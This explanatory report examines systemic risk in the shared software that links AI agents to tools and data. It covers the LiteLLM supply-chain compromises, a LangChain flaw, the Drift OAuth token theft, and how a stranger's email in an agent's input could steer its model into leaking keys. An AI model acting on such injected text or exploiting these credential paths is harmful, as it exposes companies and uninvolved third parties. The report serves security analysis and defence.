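# Systemic risk from the shared software that connects AI agents to data, tools and users

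## What the orchestration layer is and what the systemic-risk claim says

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to carry out tasks in other software. A person sets the goal and the agent works out the steps. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists three features that distinguish agents from the models they run on: an agent chooses and adapts how it pursues its goal, it can use tools and other AI systems, and it acts directly on outside systems, for instance by making a payment.

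A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Other software has to fetch emails, look up ledgers, store passwords and send payment orders. That software is the orchestration layer, which consists of the frameworks, gateways, connectors, credential stores and hosted platforms that connect AI models to users, data and tools. Organisations seldom write all of it themselves. They install the same free libraries, rent the same services and build to the same specifications. The systemic-risk claim is that, because of this sharing, a single failure in part of the layer could harm many organisations at once and, through them, people who have never heard of it.

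### One invoice run, step by step

Suppose a furniture maker lets an agent pay its suppliers. An accounts clerk types an instruction to pay the invoices due that day.

The instruction goes to the agent program, which the company's developers built with an agent framework, a code library such as LangChain. The framework sends the instruction to a model with a list of available tools, reads the reply, carries out any tool call in it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. It repeats these steps until the model returns a final answer. The company typically runs the program on its own servers or in rented cloud space. Everything in the task passes through the program, so a flaw in it can alter any later step. A company without developers may instead rent a hosted agent platform, a vendor's service that builds, runs and stores agents for many customers. The vendor's machines then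 carry out most of the later steps for every customer.

Requests to the model go through a gateway, such as LiteLLM. A gateway translates requests from many applications into the formats of many model providers, tracks spending and can switch to a second provider when the first does not respond. Some companies run their own gateway for all departments, and others subscribe to one hosted by a vendor. Whoever controls the gateway can read every prompt and reply, and has the keys to the company's accounts with the model providers. The model itself is outside the orchestration layer and is run by a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In the invoice run, the model's first reply is a request to search the inbox for invoices.

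A connector carries out the search. Each connector gives an agent access to one tool or data source, and many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification for how AI applications communicate with connectors, which Anthropic first published in 2024. The email company or a third party may run the connector, or the furniture maker may run a copy of one that a volunteer wrote. The connector can read the mailbox and often send from it. Anybody can email an invoice, so strangers can put text into the run that steers the model. A similar connector to the accounting system returns purchase orders, amounts owed and suppliers' bank details, and can change them if the furniture maker gave it permission to write.

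The agent now has a list of payments but no authority to make them. The authority comes from a credential store, which releases a token, a string of characters that the bank accepts as proof of permission. The company, a cloud provider or the hosted agent platform may run the store. Anyone who holds the token can usually use it. A payment connector sends the order and the token to the bank, which moves the money to the payee, a small hinge maker that can then pay its own staff.

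Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain that runs from the developer of a model through deployers, who adapt it, to the user, and ends with the "recipient", who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it. The hinge firm is a recipient. They also argue that nobody along the chain has a complete picture, and the invoice run supports this. The bank receives a valid token, the model provider handles text, the gateway's operator watches traffic, and the clerk is told that the job is done. One reason they give for users overlooking risks applies especially well here, which is that a risk can arise from the way parts interact. An inbox connector that reads strangers' mail does limited damage by itself, but if it is in the same loop as a payment connector, a stranger has a possible path to the company's bank account.

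### Code, services and specifications

If thousands of companies run agents like this one, they may share code that each company installs, a service that one company operates, or a written specification.

Each company that uses shared code, such as the LangChain library, has its own copy, which keeps running even if the library's maintainers stop work. A flaw in all the copies can harm each company when an attacker exploits it there, and a bad new version can harm each company when it updates. The damage may therefore spread over days or months, and so may the repair, because every company has to replace its own copy.

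A hosted gateway or agent platform is a service run by one operator. A complete outage affects all its customers within minutes, and one repair by the operator can restore service for all of them. If the operator also holds its customers' data and credentials, a single break-in can expose them all while the service appears to run normally.

MCP is a specification, so it cannot have an outage. It fails when an ambiguous passage or unsafe default is built into many independently written connectors, giving products that share no code the same weakness. Correcting the specification protects nobody until developers update those products. A common specification also makes it easier to swap one connector for another, which can reduce dependence on any single supplier.

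Real products do not always fit just one of these types. The security company CrowdStrike installs software on each customer's computers but sends out the updates itself. In July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows devices, and people had to repair each one by hand. The failure spread as quickly as a service outage but was as slow to fix as a fault in installed code, which is about the worst combination possible. *AI and systemic risk* (2025), a report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors financial stability, cites the case but misdates it by a year.

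### What makes a risk systemic

Few large failures are systemic in the sense that financial authorities use. The standard definition comes from *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote for the G20 governments after the financial crisis. It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that (i) is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and (ii) could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production, trade and jobs outside finance. The European Union uses a similar test in the regulation that governs its Systemic Risk Board, but also counts harm to the internal market.

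Under the guidance, an impairment of financial services counts as systemic only if it has significant spillovers to the real economy. A collapse in asset prices that makes people poorer and cuts their spending does not count unless it also interrupts a financial service, for example by weakening banks so that they lend less.

A big loss at one firm fails this test too. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) cites the trader known as the London Whale, whose unauthorised trades cost JPMorgan £4.4 billion in 2012, as an example of what operational weakness can cost one firm. JPMorgan's customers could still pay their bills. By the same reasoning, an agent that sends £2 million to a fraudster might put the furniture maker out of business without creating a systemic event. The test is hard to meet. According to the Bank of England, no operational incident in the financial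 sector had materially affected financial stability up to March 2024, although operational problems had amplified the stress around British liability-driven investment funds in September 2022.

Market power is a separate concern from systemic risk. In *The Risks of Generative AI Agents to Financial Services*, a September 2024 brief for the Roosevelt Institute, Todd Phillips lists systemic risk and reduced competition as distinct dangers, and includes high prices, slow innovation and greater inequality under the latter. If the vendor of a dominant gateway doubles its price over three years, its customers are worse off but can keep operating. The two dangers can overlap, however. The 2009 guidance counts a sharp rise in the cost of a financial service as a disruption, so a sudden and prohibitive price increase might qualify. Phillips also points out that customers of a dominant supplier may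 have no alternative when its agents malfunction.

Applied literally, the financial definition fits the invoice agent awkwardly. If ten thousand companies cannot send payment orders one morning, the banks are in perfect health and the suppliers are unpaid all the same. Hospitals, power companies and tax offices can also run agents, and their services matter to an economy whether or not a bank is in trouble. It makes sense to keep the logic of the definition and widen its object: systemic risk is the risk that a failure disrupts a service on which an economy or society relies, beyond the losses of the organisation where it began. (The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase in a different legal sense, for the most capable general-purpose models.)

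The guidance names size, substitutability and interconnectedness as the main criteria for judging systemic importance. Under size, it notes that institutions too small to matter individually can matter as a cluster if they get into distress at the same time. A shared software component can create such a cluster from otherwise unconnected companies. The guidance also treats systemic importance as a matter of degree that changes with circumstances. A two-hour outage, for example, could matter more on the last payday before Christmas than on a quiet Tuesday in August.

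### The claim in four premises

Put in a form that evidence can test, the claim about the orchestration layer comes to this:

1. Many organisations share a component.
2. Its failure hits them together.
3. They cannot replace it in time.
4. The harm reaches people who never used it.

*Many organisations share a component.* Some choose it deliberately, as when the furniture maker signs a contract with a hosted gateway. Others have an indirect dependency, which means they rely on a supplier's supplier. For example, the furniture maker may rent an agent platform and never learn that it runs on the same gateway library as its competitors' systems. Customer counts leave out these indirect dependencies. Evidence that companies spread their use across many unrelated products with little common code would count against the premise.

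*Its failure hits them together.* This could happen in two ways. In a common shock, one event directly affects many organisations because they use the same component. In contagion, a failure spreads from one organisation or agent to the next, for example when a compromised agent at the furniture maker emails instructions to the agent that handles orders at the hinge firm.

Simultaneous failure matters even if shared software breaks down no more often than other software. If a thousand companies each have an invoice agent that fails on one working day in a hundred, and the failures are independent, about ten agents fail on a typical day and thirty failures in a day would be extremely rare. If three hundred of those companies instead depend on one hosted gateway that causes all their failures, still on one day in a hundred, the average remains ten. But about seven agents fail on most days,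 and about 307 fail on one day in a hundred. This difference matters to a regulator or an insurer, though an individual company has no reason to care because its own odds are unchanged. The assumption of simultaneous failure is weaker where companies install updates on different days or keep older versions, because the same flaw then reaches them at different times.

*They cannot replace it in time.* The time available depends on the service. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expects the financial system to be able to complete critical UK payments by the end of the day they are due, even in severe but plausible scenarios. An ordinary invoice not due for another month can wait a few days. A manual process can also serve as the replacement. If the gateway fails, a clerk can pay the suppliers through the bank's website, provided the company still employs someone who knows how.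 The advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board list complete reliance on AI, to the point where people can no longer do the tasks themselves, as a potential source of systemic risk. They mean something much broader than accounts payable, but a weaker form of that reliance would be enough to remove the manual fallback.

*The harm reaches people who never used it.* Reed and colleagues place these people at the end of the chain. They are the hinge maker and, if wages are late, its staff. Cash reserves, credit lines and patience absorb many short interruptions before they reach these people. This is probably the hardest premise to establish, because companies record their own downtime far more carefully than the trouble it causes for others.

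The systemic-risk claim needs all four, but fewer can still support a lesser worry. If many companies share a component and lose money together when it fails, their insurers face claims on many policies from one cause, which the industry calls accumulation risk. Insurers face this risk even if no service to the public stops.

### Who argues it, and about which part of the technology

The fullest treatment in this group of texts is the report to the European Systemic Risk Board. Its four authors sort the causes of financial crises into five sources:

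- Liquidity mismatch: banks owe money that depositors can withdraw at once and own loans they cannot quickly sell.
- Common exposure: many institutions face the same specific risk.
- Interconnectedness: exposures link institutions, either in a chain or around a hub.
- Lack of substitutability: very few suppliers provide a critical service.
- Leverage: debt magnifies booms and busts.

They then compare these five sources with eleven existing features of AI and two potential ones in a grid, marking each combination in which the feature creates or amplifies the source. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems is marked for all five sources. Concentration among suppliers is marked for four, as is model uniformity, where many institutions rely on the same model or data. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2026), a short version of the report, singles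 out five features that could amplify risks in the financial system: those three, excessive trust in AI, and speed.

Three of the five sources correspond closely to the premises above. Common exposure covers shared components that fail for everybody, interconnectedness covers contagion and failure at a hub, and lack of substitutability covers replacement. The other two, liquidity mismatch and leverage, are specific to finance, so a bank that uses a gateway has both but the gateway itself has neither. The grid is weak evidence because its marks are yes-or-no judgements by the authors, who point out that a feature with two marks could be more dangerous than one with four. They also hold that the risks come from how firms and individuals choose to use AI and are not inherent in the technology. If so, sensible deployment might remove much of the problem.

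The July 2026 paper by Reed and colleagues is about regulation, mainly who is accountable for an agent's actions. In a short passage on systemic risk, they describe two dangers. The first is correlated behaviour, in which agents deployed by different firms may converge on the same strategy without any agreement between the firms, because the agents were trained on overlapping data and built on similar models. The second is infrastructure concentration, in which critical functions depend on a few cloud and model providers. Each provider becomes a single point of failure, meaning that if it fails, everything that depends on it stops because no substitute is ready. For both dangers, Reed and colleagues rely on a 2026 report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee and present no data of their own. Microsoft, itself a large cloud provider, funded the research, and the authors take responsibility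 for the views. They overstate how new the correlation problem is when they write that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional. Depositors in a bank run act alike without agreeing to, and the advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board note that risk managers already respond alike because they learnt the same theory from the same textbooks.

None of these works is about the orchestration layer. The European report comes closest, in a sentence about financial institutions whose agents rely on a limited number of "foundational models and tools", but it does not discuss the tools further. Phillips, in the Roosevelt Institute brief, warns that a technical failure or security breach at one provider of AI agents could affect the agents of a large part of the population. This fits a hosted agent platform but leaves out libraries, connectors and specifications. The Bank of England lists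 faults in commonly used software among the incidents that could have systemic effects. A fault in a gateway library would qualify, though the passage concerns software in general.

So the case that the orchestration layer poses a systemic risk rests partly on an analogy with models and clouds, which holds better in some respects than in others. The European report attributes the small number of model providers mainly to the enormous cost of building a model. A small team can write a gateway or a connector, so if their use is still concentrated, convenience and habit are more likely causes. Such habits might be easier to break. A gateway also reduces the dependence on model providers that these authors fear, because it lets a company change models with a line of configuration, but the company then depends on the gateway.

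The layer looks riskier than the models in two respects. First, a model provider receives text, while credential stores and connectors hold the keys to customers' accounts. An intruder in the layer could therefore read mail and move money in the name of every customer whose keys are stored there. Second, a company generally knows which model it pays for, but it may not know that its vendor's product contains a free library until that library fails, and it may have no contract with the library's developers.

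## Compromised software that many agent systems install

A company can run a library that nobody there chose. Python, the language of most agent frameworks, has a public store of free packages called the Python Package Index (PyPI). A single command installs a package along with every other package it depends on. Each package lists its dependencies and the versions it accepts. If the list sets no upper limit on a dependency's version, the installer usually takes the newest one available at the time.

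The furniture maker's developers might install the LiteLLM gateway library on purpose, or they might install a connector that depends on it without noticing. Installation is often automatic, because many companies have build servers that rebuild their software from fresh downloads whenever someone changes the code. A new version can be running inside the company within minutes of appearing on PyPI.

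*LiteLLM Hack*, by the AI research company FutureSearch, counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM. Of these, 2,054 (88%) would have accepted the malicious versions released in March 2026. The most common arrangement, in 1,388 packages, was a minimum version with no maximum. Many of these packages may have hardly any users, so the 88% is a poor guide to the share of companies at risk. The count also leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM indirectly, through another package.

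An installed library runs with the permissions of whoever started it. On a developer's laptop or a build server, it can generally read stored passwords and tokens, which may give access to the company's cloud account, source code, databases and accounts with model providers. Malicious code can copy these credentials in seconds, and deleting the code doesn't invalidate the copies.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

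The attack began with Trivy, a free security tool that LiteLLM's build server used to check software for known vulnerabilities. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers tampered with Trivy's releases on 19 March so that the tool stole credentials from the machines that ran it. LiteLLM's server fetched Trivy without specifying a version, and the altered tool sent the attackers the server's token for publishing on PyPI. Shortly afterwards, LiteLLM's users were also compromised through an automatic download.

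At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used the token to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7, and 13 minutes later they published 1.82.8. They uploaded both directly to PyPI, so the project's public source code did not contain the malicious code. In 1.82.7, that code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway server, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nothing there used LiteLLM. Both versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and similar secrets and sent them to the attackers.

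A mistake by the attackers exposed the attack. At 10:58 a FutureSearch engineer's code editor started an MCP connector, which installed LiteLLM 1.82.8, released six minutes earlier, as an indirect dependency. The engineer's own project was safe because it specified an older version, but that setting did not apply to the connector. The malicious code unintentionally kept relaunching itself until about 11,000 processes froze the laptop. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the engineer's session with an AI coding assistant, which at first attributed the problem to an ordinary software fault and wrote that the code was not malware.

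Published figures for how long the two versions were available differ by almost a factor of four. The *Security Update* (2026) from LiteLLM's maintainer gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's analysis of downloads gives 46 minutes, with PyPI blocking the package at 11:25. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, which is almost certainly right. PyPI received the first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, or at 11:58, counting from 10:39. By his own timeline, FutureSearch's engineer downloaded a fresh copy to confirm the problem and wrote to PyPI in that same minute, which he couldn't have done if PyPI had blocked the package at 11:25. The block must have come at about 13:10. LiteLLM's team and PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

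PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions of LiteLLM. Users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations while the malicious versions were available took whatever version was newest. FutureSearch's widely repeated figure of 46,996 downloads covers only the first 46 minutes.

Nobody has published a count of the machines that ran the malicious code. Download totals do not provide one, because a build server that rebuilds a product fifty times in a morning can account for fifty downloads, and the totals include the copy that FutureSearch's engineer examined in an isolated container. Many people who received version 1.82.7 never started the gateway server. LiteLLM reports that the attack did not affect customers of its hosted service or users of its official container image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with fixed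 versions of its components. The attack therefore probably affected developers' laptops and build servers more than gateways in daily operation.

### Exposure and confirmed harm

Datadog Security Labs advised companies to assume that all credentials on any machine that had installed a malicious version were stolen. The advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that anyone used the credentials. According to Assured (2026), the security company Wiz did see attackers check that stolen secrets worked and then use them inside victims' cloud accounts, in some cases within about a day.

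Few victims have been publicly identified. One is FutureSearch, whose *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes the damage as minimal, with no leak of user data. A much more serious case is Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models. OffSeq's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign Update 005* (2026), a machine-written summary named after the group behind the attacks, calls Mercor the first confirmed victim and puts the theft at about 4 terabytes, including user databases and biometric identity documents. It also states that the intruders used stolen credentials to enter Mercor's private network, so the link to LiteLLM is indirect. If the summary is accurate, the harm reached people who had probably never heard of LiteLLM, but it did not interrupt a service the public relies on.

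The largest figures come from an archive of stolen data that the security company Hudson Rock analysed in August. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026), published on Hudson Rock's own site, reports that the archive contains 433,909 files. Hudson Rock attributed 118,829 "runner dumps", or copies of the data on a build server during a job, to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon, Samsung and Siemens. This is strong evidence that secrets from many large companies leaked, although Hudson Rock sells access to the data and has a reason to stress its importance.

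Some of the data may not have come from LiteLLM. The number of attributed dumps almost equals PyPI's count of all downloads of the two malicious versions. If every dump came from LiteLLM, nearly every download must have ended up on a build server, run the malicious code and left a trace of the company that owned the server, unless individual machines sent many dumps. They may have done so, since the code kept relaunching itself. But the same group had also compromised Trivy, which companies typically run on build servers, and some of the data could easily have come from there.

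The number of domains may overstate or understate the number of victims. Hudson Rock found one case in which an employee's email address pointed to SiriusXM while the server belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz, and it couldn't link many files to any company. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) misreports the archive's roughly 434,000 files as 434,000 affected "software pipelines". InfoStealers reports a theft of 250 gigabytes from S&P Global, but its source is a ransomware group's own website.

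### A second compromise seven months later

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed container images, a private repository for releases and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. Attackers still got past these measures on 21 October 2026. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

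Early reports, including Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), repeated LiteLLM's first theory that the attackers had found login tokens in the logs of an internal system. LiteLLM later corrected parts of its early account, and The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises its final analysis. In May somebody had put a configuration file containing a master key in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October the attackers used the key to reach an experimental agent platform that held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account. They used that token to obtain the tokens of two engineers. Early in the week of the malicious release, LiteLLM relaxed its publishing rule so that any two engineers could release a version together.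 On 21 October the attackers used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

The malicious version was on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters and was downloaded roughly 49,000 times. The rate was under 500 downloads a minute, compared with nearly 800 in March. It may have fallen because more users had stopped installing the newest version automatically, but the two counts come from different sources and the October count excludes container images. The official container image, which had been safe in March, was malicious this time. Within about four and a half hours, the attackers were testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense.

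### The LangChain flaw and other accidents

LangChain, the agent framework in the invoice example, had a serious but unintentional flaw. Agent programs often save their state, such as the conversation so far, as text and load it again later. LangChain labels its own objects in that text so that the loading function can rebuild them. The saving functions did not check whether ordinary data contained the same label, so an attacker who got labelled data into the agent's state could make the loading function treat it as a genuine LangChain object.

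Under the default settings of the time, the loading function could then insert secrets from the machine's environment into the result. An attacker could also make it create certain objects with settings the attacker chose, which might trigger network requests or, in some circumstances, run code. The labelled data could come from a model's reply, which a stranger's email can influence. In the invoice run, such an email could therefore expose the company's keys.

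The security company Cyata reported the flaw, CVE-2025-68664, in early December 2025. LangChain acknowledged it within a day or so and published an advisory about three weeks later, with patched versions for its current and older release lines. The patch also stopped the loading function from reading secrets by default. The disclosure described no attacks, and there appears to be no public record of exploitation at scale. The lack of reports is only moderately reassuring, because an attack could look like an agent loading its own saved state.

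Attackers could exploit other accidental flaws in the layer only under certain conditions. LiteLLM (2026) describes a critical login bypass that affected only gateways with a particular off-by-default option switched on. LiteLLM also fixed a weakness, inherited from Anthropic's MCP software kit, that an attacker could reach only with a valid LiteLLM key. The LangChain flaw affected only applications that saved and reloaded data an outsider could influence. An attacker who publishes a malicious release faces no such limits, because they can write code that works on nearly every machine that installs it.

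Attackers can still exploit an accidental flaw quickly. In April 2026 LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in how its gateway checked keys, which could give outsiders access to the gateway's database. Penligent reports that the security company Sysdig saw targeted attempts to exploit it about 36 hours after the advisory spread through the feeds that security teams follow.

People often compare such flaws to Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a free library that records events in Java programs. It became public in December 2021. If an attacker got a program to log specially written text, Log4j could fetch and run code from an address in that text. The library was inside thousands of products, and many companies spent weeks finding where they used it. In 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It also found that exploitation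 had been less severe than many experts predicted, and knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used the vulnerability.

The LangChain flaw resembles Log4Shell in that hostile text could trigger it and the library is hidden inside other products. It was harder to exploit, though, because Log4j only had to log the text. The LiteLLM attacks are less like Log4Shell because the malicious code came in an update, whereas Log4Shell remained a threat to companies that were slow to update. The malicious LiteLLM versions were also gone from PyPI within hours, but by then the attackers already had the secrets.

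### Does it help if everyone uses different software?

The argument that shared software is dangerous in itself predates AI agents. Its best-known statement is *CyberInsecurity* (2003), in which Geer, Bace, Gutmann and colleagues discussed the dominance of Microsoft Windows. If nearly all computers run the same system, they wrote, nearly all have the same vulnerabilities, and an attack that works on one can spread to the rest. They called this a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members included rivals of Microsoft, published the paper.

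Birman and Schneider replied in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the value of diversity depends on the type of attack. Uniformity helps against attacks that exploit bad settings, because experts can work out one safe configuration for everyone to use. Diversity helps against attacks that exploit programming errors. They thought that computers could supply it automatically, by rearranging each copy of a program so that an exploit written for one copy fails on others. Neither does much against an attacker who abuses trust, for instance by using a stolen password. They concluded that a monoculture with automatic variation is a sensible defence.

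Automatic variation would probably have done little in either case. LangChain's flaw was in its logic, so a copy with a rearranged memory layout would have made the same mistake. The LiteLLM attackers relied on trust, and their code ran as an ordinary part of the package. Ordinary differences between companies' software did help. Companies that used a different gateway and had no hidden copy of LiteLLM were safe from the malicious releases, as were those that stayed on an older version.

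An attack can hit fewer companies at once when they use different products, but a company that uses more products itself may be less safe because attackers have more ways in. Suppose each package has a 1% chance per year of a malicious release. A company that uses one package has a 1% chance of receiving malicious code. If it uses five, and the releases are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, and a single bad package may be enough to expose all the secrets on the machine. In May 2026, for example, attackers published a malicious version of the Python library of Mistral, a French model provider. LiteLLM's users did not receive it through the gateway, because LiteLLM contacts Mistral directly and does not install that library.

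Defenders of shared components argue that popular code gets more scrutiny and that one fix serves everyone. The LangChain case supports this argument fairly well. An outside researcher examined the code and told the maintainers about a flaw privately, and a patch was ready for all users when the flaw became public. However, the flaw was in every earlier release of the older version line, even though the framework is very popular, and the patch protects only users who install it.

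Scrutiny helped less in the LiteLLM case. PyPI received 13 reports from users, but the first came only after an error by the attackers had crashed a laptop. Popularity may have sped up the response a little. Three days later the same group compromised telnyx, a less widely used telephone package, and PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to block it, over an hour longer than it took to block LiteLLM. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and a popular package also reaches far more machines per minute before anyone notices. After March LiteLLM hired outside auditors and started paying for reports of vulnerabilities. This uncovered flaws in the gateway, but the October attackers got in with a key that the company had forgotten to cancel.

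PyPI's block stopped new downloads from the index for everybody, but each victim had to replace its own stolen credentials. In August, Hudson Rock was still warning that organisations had working secrets in the archive without knowing it. Attackers can also study shared patches to find the flaws they fix. For this reason, LiteLLM announced in October that it would distribute fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities through a private registry before publishing them for everyone, which means some users will be protected before others.

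Sharing software seems more defensible for accidental flaws than for malicious releases. The odds of an accident don't obviously rise when more companies use a library, and one patch can reach all of them. But attackers choose their targets, and a stolen publishing token is more useful to them if the package is popular. Updating more slowly offers some protection, and PyPI suggests waiting about three days before installing a new version. However, three days is twice as long as attackers needed to start attacking the LiteLLM database flaw, so PyPI advises companies to install security patches without the wait. If everyone waited, fewer people would discover malware the way the FutureSearch engineer did, by installing it six minutes after its release.

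## Connectors and stored credentials that open many organisations at once

Attackers had to get their code to run on each victim's machines to steal credentials through LiteLLM. A vendor that stores credentials for its customers is an easier target, because an intruder who steals them can act as every one of those customers without accessing the customers' own computers.

Vendors hold these credentials because of delegated access, the usual way for one online service to act inside another. Suppose the furniture maker keeps its customer records with Salesforce, which sells sales and support databases, and wants another vendor's sales agent to read them. A manager clicks "connect" in the agent vendor's product. Salesforce asks the manager to log in, lists the permissions the agent vendor is requesting and asks for approval. It then issues two tokens under a common standard called OAuth, and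 the agent vendor stores both. The access token is short-lived, often lasting about an hour. The refresh token lets the agent vendor obtain new access tokens without asking the manager again.

This is safer than giving the vendor a password, because the permissions can be narrower than the manager's own and the company can cancel the tokens separately. But the manager has already logged in, so a thief with the tokens doesn't need a password or confirmation by phone, and the thief's requests look to Salesforce like those of an approved application. If 700 companies have clicked "connect", someone who steals all the vendor's stored tokens can get into 700 customer databases.

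### The Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. According to The Record, Salesloft, a sales software company, had bought Drift the year before, and customers typically connect it to Salesforce and other systems to track their dealings with buyers. Drift therefore held tokens for its customers' Salesforce databases and, in some cases, their email.

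Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, and published Mandiant's findings on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. From March to June 2025 an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that hosts source code, and copied code and secrets from it. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services and took customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft kept secrets for its cloud systems in GitHub, so the security of those systems depended on GitHub too. In September CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had still not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or why the tokens were in the cloud environment.

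The thefts from customers began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August, according to Google's advisory on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers exported records of customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They then searched these records for passwords and cloud keys, which Google's team believes were their main aim. The team found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

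Cloudflare (2025), an internet security and delivery company, published an unusually detailed account of its losses. It had used Drift so that website visitors could contact it. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce database on 12 August and returned over the following days to count records and study how the support staff worked. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed the events from other logs.

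Cloudflare does not ask customers to put keys in support requests, but some had done so. It found 104 of its API tokens, which let programs control a Cloudflare account, in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use. The customers who had pasted in those tokens may never have heard of Drift. The attacker also seems to have tried using credentials from one organisation's data to get into another's account. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's database, the attacker tested a token that belonged to a Cloudflare customer, but it was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from but suggests it may have come from another Drift customer's data.

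Estimates of the number of victims vary widely. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. A September article in The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The larger figure includes possible victims, but the smaller one omits any company that did not disclose an impact. Cloudflare wrote that the breach affected hundreds of organisations, which is probably the right order of magnitude.

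On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. An advantage of the shared arrangement was that this central shutdown protected even customers who didn't know anything was wrong. However, it did not disable keys in the text that the attackers had already copied. Cloudflare heard about the breach on 23 August and told its customers on 2 September, 16 days after the main theft.

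The revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft first said the attack affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's team reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them to read mail in a very small number of accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as stolen. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens itself, but customers who had connected other products with API keys, which are long-lasting passwords for programs, had to cancel each key in those products.

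The response also interrupted services that the attackers had left running. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales product as a precaution, although Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance there. Users of that product temporarily lost their sales forecasts and had to import contacts from files, but they could still make calls and send emails. The breach is good evidence for the first two premises of the systemic-risk claim, that many organisations share a component and that its failure affects them together, but poor evidence that services people rely on will stop, because a company can manage for 11 days without a chatbot on its website.

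### Why an agent's permissions make the loss larger

The Drift attackers would have done the same damage with tokens from an ordinary program that had the same permissions, because they did not need to trick the chat agent or even use it. Agents increase this risk because they tend to get more permissions than ordinary programs and keep them for longer.

The furniture maker might connect two products to its customer database. One is a contact form that adds new enquiries. Its developer knows in advance what it will do, so the company can limit it to creating records. A thief with its token could fill the database with junk but could not read it. The other is an agent that answers questions about past orders, complaints and deliveries. Nobody knows which records it will need until a customer asks, so the company is likely to let it read all of them, and a thief with its token could copy the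 whole database. Cloudflare's loss was of this second kind, because a tool for contacting the company had access to the full text of its support cases.

An agent also needs permission to work when nobody is there to approve it, and refresh tokens provide this. The Drift attackers stole refresh tokens along with access tokens, and they returned to Cloudflare's data on several days over most of a week. If the stolen tokens had expired after an hour and could not be renewed, the attackers would probably have had to go back to Drift's store for new ones each time.

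Companies can limit both problems, though the measures make outside products less convenient to use. Cloudflare recommends that companies give each product only the permissions it needs and accept its tokens only from known internet addresses. The second measure might have worked well here, because Salesloft publishes the addresses that genuine Drift traffic comes from. It also warned that any use of a Drift token from elsewhere was suspect. A customer database that enforced the list would have rejected stolen tokens used from other addresses. The list would not have helped if the attackers had sent their requests through Drift's own systems, which they had already entered.

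### MCP connectors and who is responsible for their safety

An agent that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) may keep credentials in many small programs instead of one vendor's store. MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that a person uses, such as a chat program, a code editor or the furniture maker's invoice agent. Each connector is a server, and the host contains a separate client to manage the connection to each one, so a host with five connectors has five clients. Many servers run on the same laptop as the host rather than in a data centre.

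When a client connects, the server returns a list of its tools with a plain-language description of each, which the host passes to the model. To send an email, the model names the tool and supplies the recipient and text, and the client forwards the request. The server then sends the email using the credentials its user has given it. The host can prompt a person to approve the request first, but it cannot observe what else the server does with the request.

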